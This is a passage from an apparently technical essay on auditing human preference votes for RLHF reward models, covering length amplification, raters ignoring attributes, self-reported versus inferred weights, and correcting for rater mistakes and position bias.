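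Formatting followed a similar pattern. Winners in the multilingual data had over three times as many headings as losers, and of three formatting features, only headings clearly increased with the multilingual reward model. But the data may not explain the whole contrast in length, because the training runs also differed. The published English run lasted 430 steps, while the multilingual run lasted 90 and used a higher learning rate.

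A simple calculation shows how such growth can start from a weak preference. Suppose a reward model adds w to the score for each standard deviation of length, and length is unrelated to everything else it rewards. Training maximizes the score minus a penalty, k, times a measure of how far the language model has moved from its starting point. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(score/k), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If lengths follow a normal distribution, the average length increases by

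w/k standard deviations

A weight of 0.05 on length changes the odds of a rater's vote from 50–50 to about 51–49. The same weight lengthens responses by half a standard deviation when the penalty is 0.1, and by five standard deviations when it is 0.01, the value Wang and colleagues used. If each standard deviation means 30% more text, an increase of five makes responses 3.7 times as long.

Real training usually stops before it reaches this solution, and a reward model may not keep rewarding length in responses far longer than those in its training data. But style can change faster than substance. A language model already writes responses of many lengths, so training can easily favor the longer ones, but it can't favor a correct answer that the model never produces. Zhang and colleagues found that formatting increased most when the model's newest responses were repeatedly scored during training.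 One round of this on 20,000 prompts had about as much effect as training on 60,000 prompts with responses collected in advance.

An auditor therefore can't dismiss a weight on style just because it is small or statistically insignificant. Even in the balanced design described earlier, detecting a weight of 0.05 would take about 12,500 independent pairs. A developer may notice the effect sooner by tracking the length and formatting of the model's responses during training.

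## Do raters ignore some attributes?

A modest weight on an attribute can mean that every rater cares about it a little, or that some care a lot and others choose as if it weren't there. Choice modelers call choosing this way attribute non-attendance, whether the rater overlooks the attribute or doesn't care about it. If a developer knew that a third of its raters never considered correctness, it could retrain or replace them. Doing so would help little if all the raters cared about correctness only moderately.

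Suppose 30% of raters ignore correctness and the other 70% give it a weight of 1.5. When two responses differ only in one error, the attentive raters pick the correct response 82% of the time and the others pick it half the time, so it gets 72% of all votes. A logit fitted to all the votes returns a weight of 0.96. If each rater votes once, the votes look exactly like those of a group in which everyone has a weight of 0.96.

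Ten comparable pairs per rater would reveal the difference. Attentive raters would pick the correct response about eight times and the others about five, so scores would vary more than if all the raters were alike:

| Correct picks out of ten | Everyone has a weight of 0.96 | 30% ignore correctness, 70% have a weight of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 11% of raters | 20% of raters |
| 6 to 8 | 70% | 49% |
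| 9 or 10 | 19% | 31% |

Classifying an individual rater is harder. In the mixed group, a rater with five correct picks has an 85% chance of being someone who ignores correctness, and a rater with seven still has a 22% chance.

### Why an attribute may have no effect

Raters may vote as if an attribute didn't exist for at least five reasons, and each calls for a different response from the developer.

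| Reason | Example | What might change the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Not caring | The rater likes lists and paragraphs equally | Nothing, unless the guidelines ask for one of them |
| Not noticing | The rater skims past "250 electoral votes" | More time, or a prompt to check numbers |
| Being unable to judge | The rater reads "250" but doesn't know the right number | A reference source or an expert rater |
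| Saving effort | The rater could look the number up but doesn't bother | Better pay, fewer pairs |
| Too narrow a range | One response is only 12 words longer | A larger difference in length |

Raters may ignore an attribute for reasons other than not caring about it. In *Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in choice experiments*, Alemu, Mørkbak and colleagues (2013) asked people why they had ignored attributes. They concluded from the answers that the usual practice of setting an ignored attribute's weight to zero is inappropriate.

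The last reason has more to do with the study than with the rater. At the earlier weight of 0.4 per 120 words, a response that is 12 words longer wins 51% of the time, which few audits could distinguish from 50%. In *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013) point out that any non-attendance a study finds applies only to the ranges it used, and that a design may contain too few choices in which a minor attribute could affect the outcome. For example, a rater might have a weight of 4 on correctness and 0.5 on warmth. A correct response would then beat an incorrect one 97% of the time when the incorrect one is warmer, and 99% when the correct one is warmer. Warmth would seem not to matter, yet the rater would pick the warmer response 62% of the time if both were correct. An audit therefore needs pairs that match on the attributes raters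 care about most.

### Asking people and tracking their eyes

The simplest way to detect non-attendance is to ask respondents about it. In *Information Processing Strategies in Stated Choice Studies*, Hensher (2004) analyzed interviews with 502 car commuters in Sydney who chose between trips with different travel times and costs, then said which attributes they had ignored. Among those who saw three attributes, 39% said they had ignored the total cost and 42% the uncertainty of the travel time.

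Hensher then fitted the choice model twice, once assuming that everyone considered every attribute, and once removing each attribute for the people who said they had ignored it. The second version fitted the choices better. It also raised the weight on total cost from 1.07 to 1.48, because people who ignored cost no longer pulled it toward zero. The value of travel time is the weight on time divided by the weight on cost, so underestimating the cost weight inflates the value of time. Assuming full attention overstated that value by 6–44%, depending on the type of travel. Similarly, if some raters ignore length, an audit that assumes they all consider it will underestimate the weight the other raters put on length, and overstate how much extra length they would need to offset an error.

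Self-reports can be unreliable because someone who says "I ignored the cost" may mean that it mattered little. Colombo, Christie and Hanley, in *What are the consequences of ignoring attributes in choice experiments*, allow for people who attend to an attribute only sometimes, which a yes-or-no question can't capture. An auditor can check the reports by estimating a separate weight for raters who say they ignored an attribute, instead of assuming that weight is zero.

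Eye-tracking avoids relying on memory. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (Fu and Li, 2025) reports that Jenke and co-authors used it in 2021 to study conjoint experiments and found that people's attention falls markedly as the number of attributes grows. The results were mostly stable, though a few effects changed sign.

But people can look at an attribute without using it. In a conjoint table, each attribute has its own cell, so a camera can record whether a person looked at it. A factual error in a chatbot's response also has a location, so eye-tracking could show whether a rater's eyes reached "250". This would help distinguish raters who missed the number from those who read it and didn't know it was wrong. Eye-tracking could not show whether a rater took account of a warm tone, which has no location in the text.

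### Inferring it from the votes

The third method requires only the votes, provided that each rater casts several. It uses the latent class model described earlier, but the analyst fixes some weights at zero so that each group ignores a different combination of attributes. The five attributes in the election example give 2⁵ = 32 groups, ranging from raters who weigh every attribute to raters who weigh none and vote at random. For each rater, the model calculates the probability of the whole series of votes in each group, then averages these probabilities, weighted by group size.

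Estimating 31 separate shares is difficult, so Hess and colleagues assume that ignoring one attribute is unrelated to ignoring another, which leaves only five shares to estimate. Under this assumption, if 30% of raters ignore correctness and 20% ignore warmth, 6% ignore both. The assumption barely worsened the fit in their data, but it could fail for preference data because a rater who is saving effort probably ignores several attributes at once.

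Scarpa, Gilbride and colleagues (2009), in *Modelling attribute non-attendance in choice experiments for rural landscape valuation*, used zero-weight groups in a survey about landscapes in Ireland. Allowing for non-attendance improved the fit, and people tended to ignore two attributes, one of them probably cost. Hole (2011), in *A discrete choice model with endogenous attribute attendance*, added a step before the choice in which people decide which attributes to consider. For patients choosing a doctor, this model fitted better than an ordinary logit and gave substantially different estimates of what they would pay.

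Some of the rates these models estimate are hard to believe. Hess and colleagues calculate that Scarpa and colleagues' results imply that 90% of people ignored cost, and they cite a figure of 61% from Campbell and colleagues. High rates also make trade-offs hard to interpret. Someone who ignores cost would pay any amount for an improvement. Similarly, if a rater ignores length, no change in length can make up for an error, so the average trade-off across all raters is infinite.

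### Weak preferences that look like none

The main objection is that models with a zero-weight group also put raters who care a little in that group. Suppose half of raters give correctness a weight of 0.3 and the other half give it a weight of 2.0, so nobody ignores it. An analyst fits a model in which each rater's weight is either zero or one other value. If each rater judges two comparable pairs, the model fits the votes perfectly by assigning 31% of raters a weight of zero and the rest a weight of 1.6. More votes from each rater would begin to reveal the mistake, but only to an analyst who tried another model.

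Hess and colleagues tested this on three surveys, of 368 British rail and bus commuters, 996 British rail commuters and 915 airline customers. First they estimated both weights instead of fixing one at zero. This fitted much better in every survey, and most of the low weights were clearly different from zero. For example, the half of the rail and bus commuters who cared less about the fare gave it about one-fourteenth as much weight as the other half did, but they still responded to it.

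They then restored the zero-weight group but let everyone else's weights vary continuously. They used a lognormal distribution, which keeps all the weights on one side of zero and allows many small values and a few very large ones. The share of people who seemed to ignore an attribute fell, often sharply:

| Attribute | Everyone else shares one weight | Everyone else's weights vary |
|---|---|---|
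| Fare, rail and bus commuters | 44% | 0% |
| Fare, rail commuters | 39% | 16% |
| Fare, airline customers | 25% | 9% |
| Travel time, rail and bus commuters | 53% | 0% |
| Free wifi, rail commuters | 94% | 80% |
| Refund for unused tickets, airline customers | 81% | 72% |

The pattern is plausible, since many travelers may really not care about wifi, while few can be indifferent to the fare. But a fall to zero doesn't prove that everyone considered the fare. A lognormal distribution can give many people a sensitivity so close to zero that they behave as if they ignored the attribute, and the model can then fit their choices without a separate group. Hess and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of distribution affects the result.

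Vij and Krueger (2017), in *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models*, studied how people choose between ways of traveling without assuming a distribution of weights in advance. They allowed four possible weights for each of four kinds of travel time and two levels of liking for each of three ways to travel, which gave 2,048 combinations. They estimated both the values of these weights and levels and how many people had each combination. Their model predicted held-out choices better than models with normal or lognormal weights.

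Only waiting time had a group with a weight of zero, containing 23% of people. Another 23% valued time inside a vehicle at just 80 cents an hour, but their weight was statistically distinguishable from zero. A model that allowed only zero and one other weight might well have counted them as ignoring in-vehicle time. When Vij and Krueger allowed just two weights for each kind of time, people seemed either almost indifferent to it or extremely sensitive.

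Even the finding that 23% ignored waiting time depended on Vij and Krueger's assumption that nobody likes spending time on travel. Without that assumption, the same 23% had an estimated value of waiting time of −$2 an hour, as if they would pay to wait. An analyst who finds this absurd can conclude that these people ignored waiting time, but the estimate could also be accurate if some travelers enjoy a pause.

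These results also make agreement between methods harder to interpret. Hess and colleagues note that the 25% of airline customers who seemed to ignore the fare is in line with an earlier study of similar choices that relied on respondents' own reports. But the more flexible model reduced the 25% to 9%, so both methods may have counted people who cared only a little about the fare as ignoring it. Similar rates also don't show that two methods identify the same people. If each method independently labeled a random 30% of raters as ignoring an attribute, the two would still agree on about 58% of raters.

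### The Arena users who seem to ignore accuracy

The same problems apply to one of the most striking estimates in the Arena study, that 16% of users put no weight on a response's accuracy score. Fradkin and colleagues inferred this share from a model rather than observing it. They assumed that users' weights follow a bell curve, with every value below zero set to zero, and 16% of the fitted curve was below zero.

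They also tried other assumptions. The last column below gives each version's log-likelihood on the 12,921 test votes minus the main version's, so higher values mean better predictions.

| Assumption about users' weights on accuracy | Result | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same weight | Nobody ignores accuracy | −36 |
| Bell curve with negative weights moved to zero | 16% have a weight of zero | 0 |
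| Bell curve with negative weights allowed | 10% prefer less accurate responses | +2 |
| Three groups | 35% near zero, 48% at a fifth of the average, 17% at 5.3 times the average | +18 |

Models that let users vary fit the votes better than one that doesn't, but the fit is nearly the same whether some users ignore accuracy or mildly dislike it. Vij and Krueger faced the same choice with waiting time. Presumably few people want errors, so a negative weight more likely comes from something that accompanies accuracy, such as caution or an unwelcome correction. The three-group version fits best and has the largest group near zero, but it predicts a typical vote only about 0.1% better.

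The results also depended on how the researchers coded accuracy. In a version that grouped the scores into low, middle and high and allowed negative weights, 22% of users preferred a low-accuracy response to a middling one, and 32% preferred a middling one to a high one. That version predicted votes less well than the main one.

The 16% may not reflect lasting differences between users either. As with tables, the method can't distinguish users with different tastes from users whose tastes change between votes. If every user ignored accuracy in about one vote in six, perhaps when asking for a joke or a poem, the data could look the same as if a sixth of users always ignored it.

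Errors by the language model that judged accuracy could have a similar effect. Suppose every user has a weight of 1.5 on true accuracy, but in 30% of pairs the judge does no better than a coin flip at picking the more accurate response. Users would then choose the response the judge rated more accurate 72% of the time, the same as in the first example, where 30% of raters ignored correctness. Fradkin and colleagues accept that judge error may explain part of the variation between users. When they compared their judge with a second one, the two put a response in different accuracy groups 27% of the time if the prompt or response was very long, and 17% of the time otherwise. Users who ask long, technical questions could seem to care less about accuracy because the judge scores the responses they get less reliably.

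In Fradkin and colleagues' simulated votes, 16% of users ignored accuracy, and the estimates also averaged 16%. This match makes a fault in the software unlikely but can't show whether real users' weights follow the assumed curve.

### What repeated votes could settle

To find out whether some users consistently ignore accuracy, an auditor would need votes from the same people over several weeks, but the few votes that Arena links to one person mostly come from a single sitting. The auditor should also insert errors into the response pairs, so that no judge has to guess which response is correct.

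With ten votes per rater, an auditor can test whether scores vary more than they would if all the raters were alike, but can't tell whether a low scorer gives the attribute no weight or a small one. Telling a weight of 0.3 from zero for one person would take about 350 pairs, more than most people would tolerate. But the auditor can pool the low scorers and test them again on new pairs.

In the opening example, suppose the auditor retests everyone who picked the correct response five times or fewer. If 30% of all raters ignore correctness, this group should pick the correct response in about 52% of the new pairs, slightly more than half because the group includes a few attentive raters who scored low by chance. If those 30% instead give correctness a weight of 0.3, the group should pick it about 60% of the time. A few hundred votes across the group would be enough to distinguish the two cases.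 A result clearly below 50% would suggest that some raters believe the false version or like something about it.

The auditor could then tell half of the low scorers the right answer before they judge another set of pairs, as in Caprini and colleagues' experiment. Raters who are told the answer and still choose at random probably don't care about errors, or are clicking without reading.

### How attention changes with the number of attributes

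So far, we have treated each rater as always using or always ignoring an attribute, but what raters attend to can also depend on which attributes are in the comparison. Fu and Li write the value of an option as a weighted sum of its attributes, with weights that add up to one, so attention to one attribute leaves less for the others. Suppose a correct response would have a utility 3 higher than a wrong one if a rater considered only correctness. If the rater divides attention equally between two attributes, the difference is 1.5 and the correct response wins 82% of the time. With five attributes, the difference is 0.6 and the correct response wins 65% of the time.

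Fu and Li argue that experiments tend to exaggerate effects because they usually present fewer attributes than people consider in real life. They cite a study in which voters punished corruption in a survey experiment but did nothing when they received the same information about their own mayor. Fu and Li's theory predicts that an effect should shrink, or even reverse, as a study adds attributes, and they report that data from existing experiments and their own support this. They also cite a conjoint study whose results did match real behavior well, and suggest that this was because people in that study considered nearly the same attributes as in real life.

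Hensher's data on commuters don't fully fit the theory. Of the commuters who saw five or six attributes, 36% said they had ignored the uncertainty of the travel time, compared with 42% of those who saw three. However, the two groups also saw different ranges of times and costs.

Edited pairs cancel unmeasured qualities, but they also draw attention to the edited attribute, which is another reason they may produce larger weights than independently written responses. If two responses are identical except that one says 270 and the other 250, the rater can see at once where they differ. The weight from such a pair may be a good estimate of how much raters dislike an error they have noticed, but in ordinary responses, where nothing draws attention to the number, they may not notice it.

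A large difference in one attribute can also draw attention away from another. Fu and Li use a theory from economics in which people give more weight to whatever stands out. If one response is five times as long as the other, a rater may think mainly about length and overlook an error that would have decided the vote if the lengths were equal. The votes would then show an interaction between length and correctness, even if the rater's views on the two are unrelated.

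The way an attribute is presented can also affect how much weight people give it. In *Does fare communication format matter*, Wallimann, Sticher and Weibel (2026) randomly showed 1,082 Swiss public transport passengers prices as amounts, as differences from their usual fare in francs, or as percentage differences. They expected both kinds of difference to increase the weight on price by making it easier to judge. They found no significant effect overall, but percentages did make passengers more sensitive to price on cheap trips, where a small sum can be a large percentage.

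An auditor can test for shifts in attention by randomly varying how many attributes differ within a pair. If all the weights shrink by the same proportion when more attributes differ, raters may just be choosing less consistently. If the weight on correctness shrinks by a larger proportion than the weight on length, the harder comparisons have changed what raters reward.

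## Can raters say what they reward?

A questionnaire asking raters how much correctness, length and tone matter to them would take much less work than any of the audits described so far, because the auditor would not need to edit responses or fit a choice model. But this works only if raters know what drives their votes and can describe it in terms the auditor can match to properties of a response.

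### Reported and inferred weights

Since the 1960s, psychologists have used a method called policy capturing to compare the weights people report with the weights they use. They ask a person to judge many cases that differ in several cues, such as job applicants with different grades and test scores, and then to say how much each cue counted. A regression of the judgments on the cues gives the inferred weights. In the early studies, which Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971) reviewed in *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing*, the reported and inferred weights matched only partly.

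Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, made the same comparison with a conjoint experiment. They had 239 people choose among three imaginary homes 14 times. Participants then divided 100% among six attributes, such as commute and lot size, according to how much each had influenced their choices. The weights they reported correlated at about 0.54 with those inferred from their choices. One or two days later, the same people repeated the task with new homes.

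| | Reported weights | Inferred weights |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two sessions | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Choices predicted correctly in the other session | 81% | 83% |

Guessing would predict 33% of choices, so the questionnaire did almost as well as the conjoint analysis. The inferred weights changed more between sessions, mostly because people chose inconsistently, and such noisy weights can't correlate strongly with anything. If the errors in the two kinds of weights are independent, the correlation without noise would be about 0.54/√(0.76 × 0.47), or 0.90.

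The home-choice experiment was an easy test of whether people know what drives their choices. Unlike raters of chatbot responses, participants saw a short list of named attributes, and right after choosing, they reported how much weight they had given each one.

### Influences that people don't suspect

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have caused them, not by observing their own thinking. They asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked about it.

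People also said they were influenced by things that had no effect. In another experiment, students read an excerpt from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving they found the excerpt, yet 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact.

If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people explain a choice correctly when the real cause is noticeable and seems like a sensible reason. A factual error that a rater has spotted meets both conditions, but an extra hundred words or a place on the right of the screen may not. Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their experiments can't show how often explanations fail in general. They also acknowledge that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly.

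A general impression can also change how people see particular qualities. Students who watched an interview in which a teacher acted cold and rigid disliked his accent and appearance more than students who watched him act warm. They believed that these traits had made them dislike him, but their dislike of him had made them dislike the traits. Similarly, a rater who likes the tone of a chatbot's response might call the response accurate.

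People may also overestimate how much information they use. According to *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2019), people judge things as different as foods and political candidates on far less information than they expect to need. A rater could sincerely plan to weigh five attributes but base the decision on only two.

### What PRISM's participants said and rewarded

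In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), participants first used sliders to show how important it was that an AI's responses be factual, safe, creative and so on. Up to four models then answered each opening prompt, and participants rated every response from 1 to 100 without seeing the numbers. After the conversation, they rated their favorite response on the same attributes, said how much each had mattered in choosing it, and wrote a comment. Their reasons correlated only weakly with the priorities they had first stated.

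Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, investigated this gap using 29,347 responses rated by 1,396 participants. They measured twelve features of each response. Seven were proxies for attributes in the survey, such as the number of numerals and capitalized words per 100 words for factuality. The other five, including length, had no counterpart in the survey. They used a regression to compare responses to the same prompt, controlling for which model wrote each response and where it appeared on the screen.

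| One standard deviation more of this feature | Change in rating, in points | Matching attribute in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 | None |
| Similarity to the prompt | +3.69 | Helpfulness |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.14 | None |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 | None |
| Coherence | +1.58 | Good writing |
| Caution phrases | +0.05 | Safety |

Participants rated helpfulness and factuality as most important, at about 89 out of 100 each, but length had the largest weight of the twelve features. Kirk and colleagues told the models to use no more than 50 words, partly to keep length from affecting the ratings, but the median response had 57 words. In responses this short, length may again be partly a proxy for content.

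Chen and colleagues then tested whether people who gave an attribute a higher priority also rewarded it more. They measured the attributes in three ways:

| Measure of an attribute | Extra reward, in points, per standard deviation of stated priority |
|---|---|
| One text feature, such as numerals and capitalized words for factuality | 0.08 |
| All twelve features, weighted by how well they predict participants' perceptions | 0.42 |
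| Other participants' average perception of the model that wrote the response | 0.93 |

The first figure is indistinguishable from zero. The third means that participants who prioritized factuality, for instance, tended to favor responses from models that other people found factual. The match disappeared when Chen and colleagues paired each priority with perceptions of a different attribute, so it can't be explained only by some participants preferring better models. After they removed the effect of the models' general quality, an effect of 0.29 remained.

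### Poor self-knowledge or poor measurement?

If raters don't know what they reward, their priorities should fail to predict their ratings however well the auditor measures the attributes. The improvement from 0.08 to 0.93 is evidence against this. Most of the text features were poor measures of what participants perceived. For example, the count of numerals and capitalized words had almost no relation to how factual participants found a response, and the feature most closely related to perceived factuality was length.

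Poor measures can hide a real match between what raters say they reward and what they actually reward. In a simple linear model, if a text feature correlates at 0.1 with the attribute as raters perceive it, a true effect of 0.93 is estimated at about 0.09. An auditor who used only the text features would conclude that raters don't know their own priorities.

But the third measure has a different advantage, because it averages many people's perceptions. This removes noise, which could improve the match even if perceptions don't guide the ratings. There were only 21 models to compare, and models that did well on one attribute usually did well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.92. The measure also describes a model's usual responses, not the particular response a participant rated.

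Preferences may also depend on the question, and a single slider can't express that. The reward for length was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones, and it rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation increase in prompt length. A participant could correctly say that brevity usually matters and still reward a long answer about abortion law.

Testing self-knowledge directly would require a good estimate of each person's weights, but participants had a median of only six conversations. The weights do seem to differ between people. Relative to how much each person's ratings vary, the weight on length averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across participants. If those weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of participants prefer shorter responses, the same share that Fradkin and colleagues estimated for Arena.

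We can know that people differ without being able to tell who prefers what. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights from two halves of that person's conversations, the two estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average. Simulated participants with real, stable differences produced correlations almost as low. An apparent mismatch between what a rater says and does could therefore come entirely from error in the inferred weight.

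### Asking for something concrete

Participants' written comments were more informative than their sliders about how much they rewarded length. Chen and colleagues searched the comments for phrases such as "too long" or "more detail". For each standard deviation increase in how often people asked for shorter responses in other conversations, they rewarded length by 0.78 points less. The result was similar when only requests from earlier conversations were counted. Participants' relative priorities on the sliders added no detectable information about how much they rewarded length.

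On the original scale, the estimates imply that someone who asked for shorter responses in every other conversation would give length 6.16 points less weight than someone who never asked for a change. That would more than cancel the average reward for length, 5.56 points, though few people ask that often. The search found only about a fifth of the requests that a human coder identified, and about a quarter of those it flagged were mistakes.

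Participants' requests showed no clear relation to their ratings in the same conversation, possibly because people complain about what they have just seen. A participant who likes moderately long responses might ask for more length after four very short responses and less after four very long ones.

Participants' reasons for choosing a response reflected how they perceived it more than what its text contained. The standardized association between a reason and the rating for the same attribute was 0.55, compared with 0.03 between a reason and the matching text feature. Someone who chose a response "because it was factual" had usually also rated it as factual, but the reason revealed little about what made it seem factual. Asking for the reason and the rating together, in similar words, probably strengthened the association between them.

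None of this personal information helped much in predicting which response someone would prefer. A model without it predicted the preferred response correctly in 65.8% of pairs. Adding a participant's comments from other conversations raised this by 0.13 percentage points. No other personal information produced a larger gain, and the sliders produced no detectable gain. Replacing the linear model with a more flexible one, still without personal information, added 1.11 points.

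### Two studies of personal taste

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back about two years later to compare four models without knowing which was which. The table shows how often participants preferred each model's first response.

| Information used to adapt the model | Chosen |
|---|---|
| The participant's own earlier ratings, along with everyone else's | 31.8% |
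| Everyone's earlier ratings | 28.5% |
| None | 22.0% |
| A written description of the participant | 17.7% |

Some descriptions contained only demographics, while others also summarized the participant's stated preferences and past conversations. The descriptions made the model less popular than one given no personal information, but largely because its responses were shorter. Outdated preferences probably don't explain the result, since 92% of participants agreed that what they wrote in 2023 still reflected their wishes. However, people may be inclined to agree with their own words, and 47% edited the text when given the chance.

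Participants also gave higher ratings to more sycophantic conversations, even with length held fixed. Presumably few people would say they want a chatbot to flatter them.

*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 60 readers about their tastes and had each choose their preferred text in 100 pairs of short literary texts. A model trained on a reader's own choices predicted 76% of the remaining ones, compared with 62–63% for the best model that used stated tastes. This gap is probably overstated, because for each set of ten test pairs, the researchers kept the version of the model trained on a reader's choices that did best on those same pairs. A simpler logit, trained on each reader's choices without this selection, reached about 62%.

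### When a reason helps an auditor

A rater's explanation is most useful when it mentions something the auditor can find in the text. If a rater writes that "250 electoral votes" is wrong, the auditor knows that the rater noticed the error, which the rater's choice alone wouldn't reveal. Not mentioning an error is weaker evidence that the rater missed it, because a rater may notice an error and write about something else.

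Raters' mistaken reasons can also be useful if the auditor inserted the errors. If a rater picks the response with the false number, 250, and calls it "more accurate", they either missed the error or believe the number is correct. If they instead write "wrong number, but much clearer", they noticed the error and chose the response anyway.

Broad reasons such as "more informative" are poor evidence about which features raters reward, because they may describe an impression that length or formatting created. Prolific, for example, tried and failed to predict votes from explanations. Raters' claims that they ignored an attribute can also mislead. To measure influences that raters wouldn't suspect or admit, such as screen position or flattery, the auditor has to vary them and count votes.

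If an auditor does use a questionnaire, it should ask about specific properties in specific situations. "Would you want 80 words or 250 for this question?" is probably more informative than "How important is conciseness?" Chen and colleagues suggest testing this by asking people about the same property in abstract and concrete terms before they rate any responses.

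## How does the way raters are asked bias the weights?

The stakes, the wording of the question, the order of the options and the length of the task can all affect which response a rater picks, even if the rater's preferences stay the same. Some of these influences shrink all the weights in an audit by a similar proportion, which leaves the trade-offs between attributes roughly intact. Others raise or lower the weight on one attribute, and collecting more votes doesn't correct this bias.

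### Random mistakes

Raters sometimes pick the response they like less. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, estimated how often this happens by asking people the same question twice. They reran eight published conjoint experiments from political science with 3,289 people. After judging five pairs, each person saw the first pair again with left and right swapped. On average, people made the same choice only 77% of the time, ranging from 73% to 81% across studies.

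Suppose a rater has a true preference but votes against it with probability τ. The earlier formula for agreement between two raters also works for one rater's two votes on the same pair, and gives an agreement rate of

R = 1 − 2τ(1 − τ)

Solving for τ gives

τ = (1 − √(2R − 1)) / 2

If raters agree with themselves 75% of the time, τ is about 15%.

These flipped votes pull every vote share toward 50%. If 70% of raters truly prefer the correct response and 15% of votes are flipped at random, the correct response gets 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 64% of the votes. To recover the true share, the auditor subtracts the flip rate τ from the observed share and divides by 1 − 2τ, which gives (0.64 − 0.15)/0.70 = 70%. To correct an AMCE, the auditor only divides by 1 − 2τ, so an observed effect of 14 percentage points becomes 20.

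Attribute weights shrink too, but not all by the same proportion. The table shows the weight an auditor would find from pairs that differ in one attribute if 15% of votes were flipped.

| True weight | Weight found | Share of the true weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.28 | 70% |
| 1.2 | 0.79 | 66% |
| 3.0 | 1.49 | 50% |

Large weights shrink more than small ones because no response can win more than 85% of the time, however much raters prefer it. If the true weights are 3.0 for correctness and 0.4 for length, an error appears to be equivalent to 5.4 standard deviations of length instead of 7.5.

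As with scale, different rates of rater mistakes can make groups with the same preferences look different. Suppose that, if raters made no mistakes, an error in a response would lower its chance of being chosen by 20 percentage points among both experts and crowdworkers. When shown the same pair twice, experts make the same choice 85% of the time and crowdworkers 70%. The audit would then find an effect of 17 points for experts and 13 for crowdworkers. Clayton and colleagues applied their correction to 1,870 differences between groups in the eight experiments. It widened 82% of the differences, narrowed 12.5% and reversed the sign of the rest.

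An auditor can sometimes estimate τ without repeating any pairs. People make the same choice in two tasks more often when the tasks have more attributes in common, so the auditor can plot agreement against the number of attributes that differ and extend the line to zero differences. In all eight experiments, this estimate was close to the one from the repeated pair.

The correction assumes that mistakes are equally common on all pairs. Clayton and colleagues found little sign that reliability depended on the attributes in their tables, although random-utility models predict more reversals when two options are close. They report that none of their 9,472 respondents mentioned noticing the repeat. Raters might remember a pair of chatbot responses more easily, so an auditor should give them plenty of other work before showing it again.

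Whether to correct the weights depends on what the developer wants to know. The corrected weights describe the raters better, but a reward model trains on the votes as they were cast, including the mistakes.

### Answers without opinions

The correction also assumes that every rater has a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training described at the start.) They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call answers with no opinion behind them non-attitudes.

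Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such answers in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. The researchers searched for cases where the same person had rated two very similar items, and counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. They found inconsistent ratings in 136 of 683 cases in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

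In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, response and model were identical. The researchers read these cases and judged 25 to be non-attitudes. One participant had scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers attributed another 14 to preferences formed on the spot, such as a view on whether a neutral answer about Kanye West as a role model is balanced or evasive. But PRISM's participants often rated several responses side by side, so a greeting's score may have depended on what appeared next to it.

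When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. Annotators who were more consistent than the median also rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average.

This shows that the choice of annotators affects the labels, but not that the new labels are better. Removing annotators at random would also change some close verdicts, so the 18.6% should be compared with the result of random removal. The link between consistency and severity may partly come from the measure, because someone who scores almost every prompt near 100 can't be inconsistent by 15 points. Both datasets also contain ratings, and a person whose scores vary may still reliably pick the better of two responses. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons, especially between responses of clearly different quality, probably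 reflect stable preferences, and that nobody yet knows whether filtering improves a reward model.

Non-attitudes can make the correction for random mistakes misleading. Suppose 30% of raters have no preference and vote at random, while the other 70% never make a mistake and penalize an error by 20 points. The estimated effect is 14 points, the true average across all raters. Agreement on repeated pairs is 85%, so the correction raises the estimate to 17, which is above the true average of 14 but below the 20-point effect among raters who have a preference.

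Repeating several pairs for each rater would help tell these cases apart, because raters without a preference would agree with themselves only about half the time. An auditor can also offer a "no preference" button to a random subset of raters. If many of them use it on questions about tone but few use it on questions of fact, the other raters' votes on tone probably include many guesses.

### Position, fatigue and range

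Some raters favor one side of the screen, as most of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did with identical stockings. The effect is small on Arena, but it can still bias an audit if an attribute tends to appear on one side. Suppose raters don't care about length, but being on the right adds 0.3 to a response's utility. If the longer response is on the right in 80% of pairs, an auditor who ignores position will estimate a weight of 0.18 on length. Randomizing the sides removes this bias, and adding a term for position to the choice model lets the auditor measure the effect.

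Repeating some pairs with the same sides and others with the sides swapped can reveal raters who choose by position. Suppose 10% of raters always pick the response on the left, and the rest agree with themselves 80% of the time. Agreement will be 82% when the sides stay the same and 72% when they are swapped. The 10-point gap equals the share of raters who choose by position. Clayton and colleagues tried both kinds of repeat in three additional surveys and reported no difference large enough to matter for their correction.

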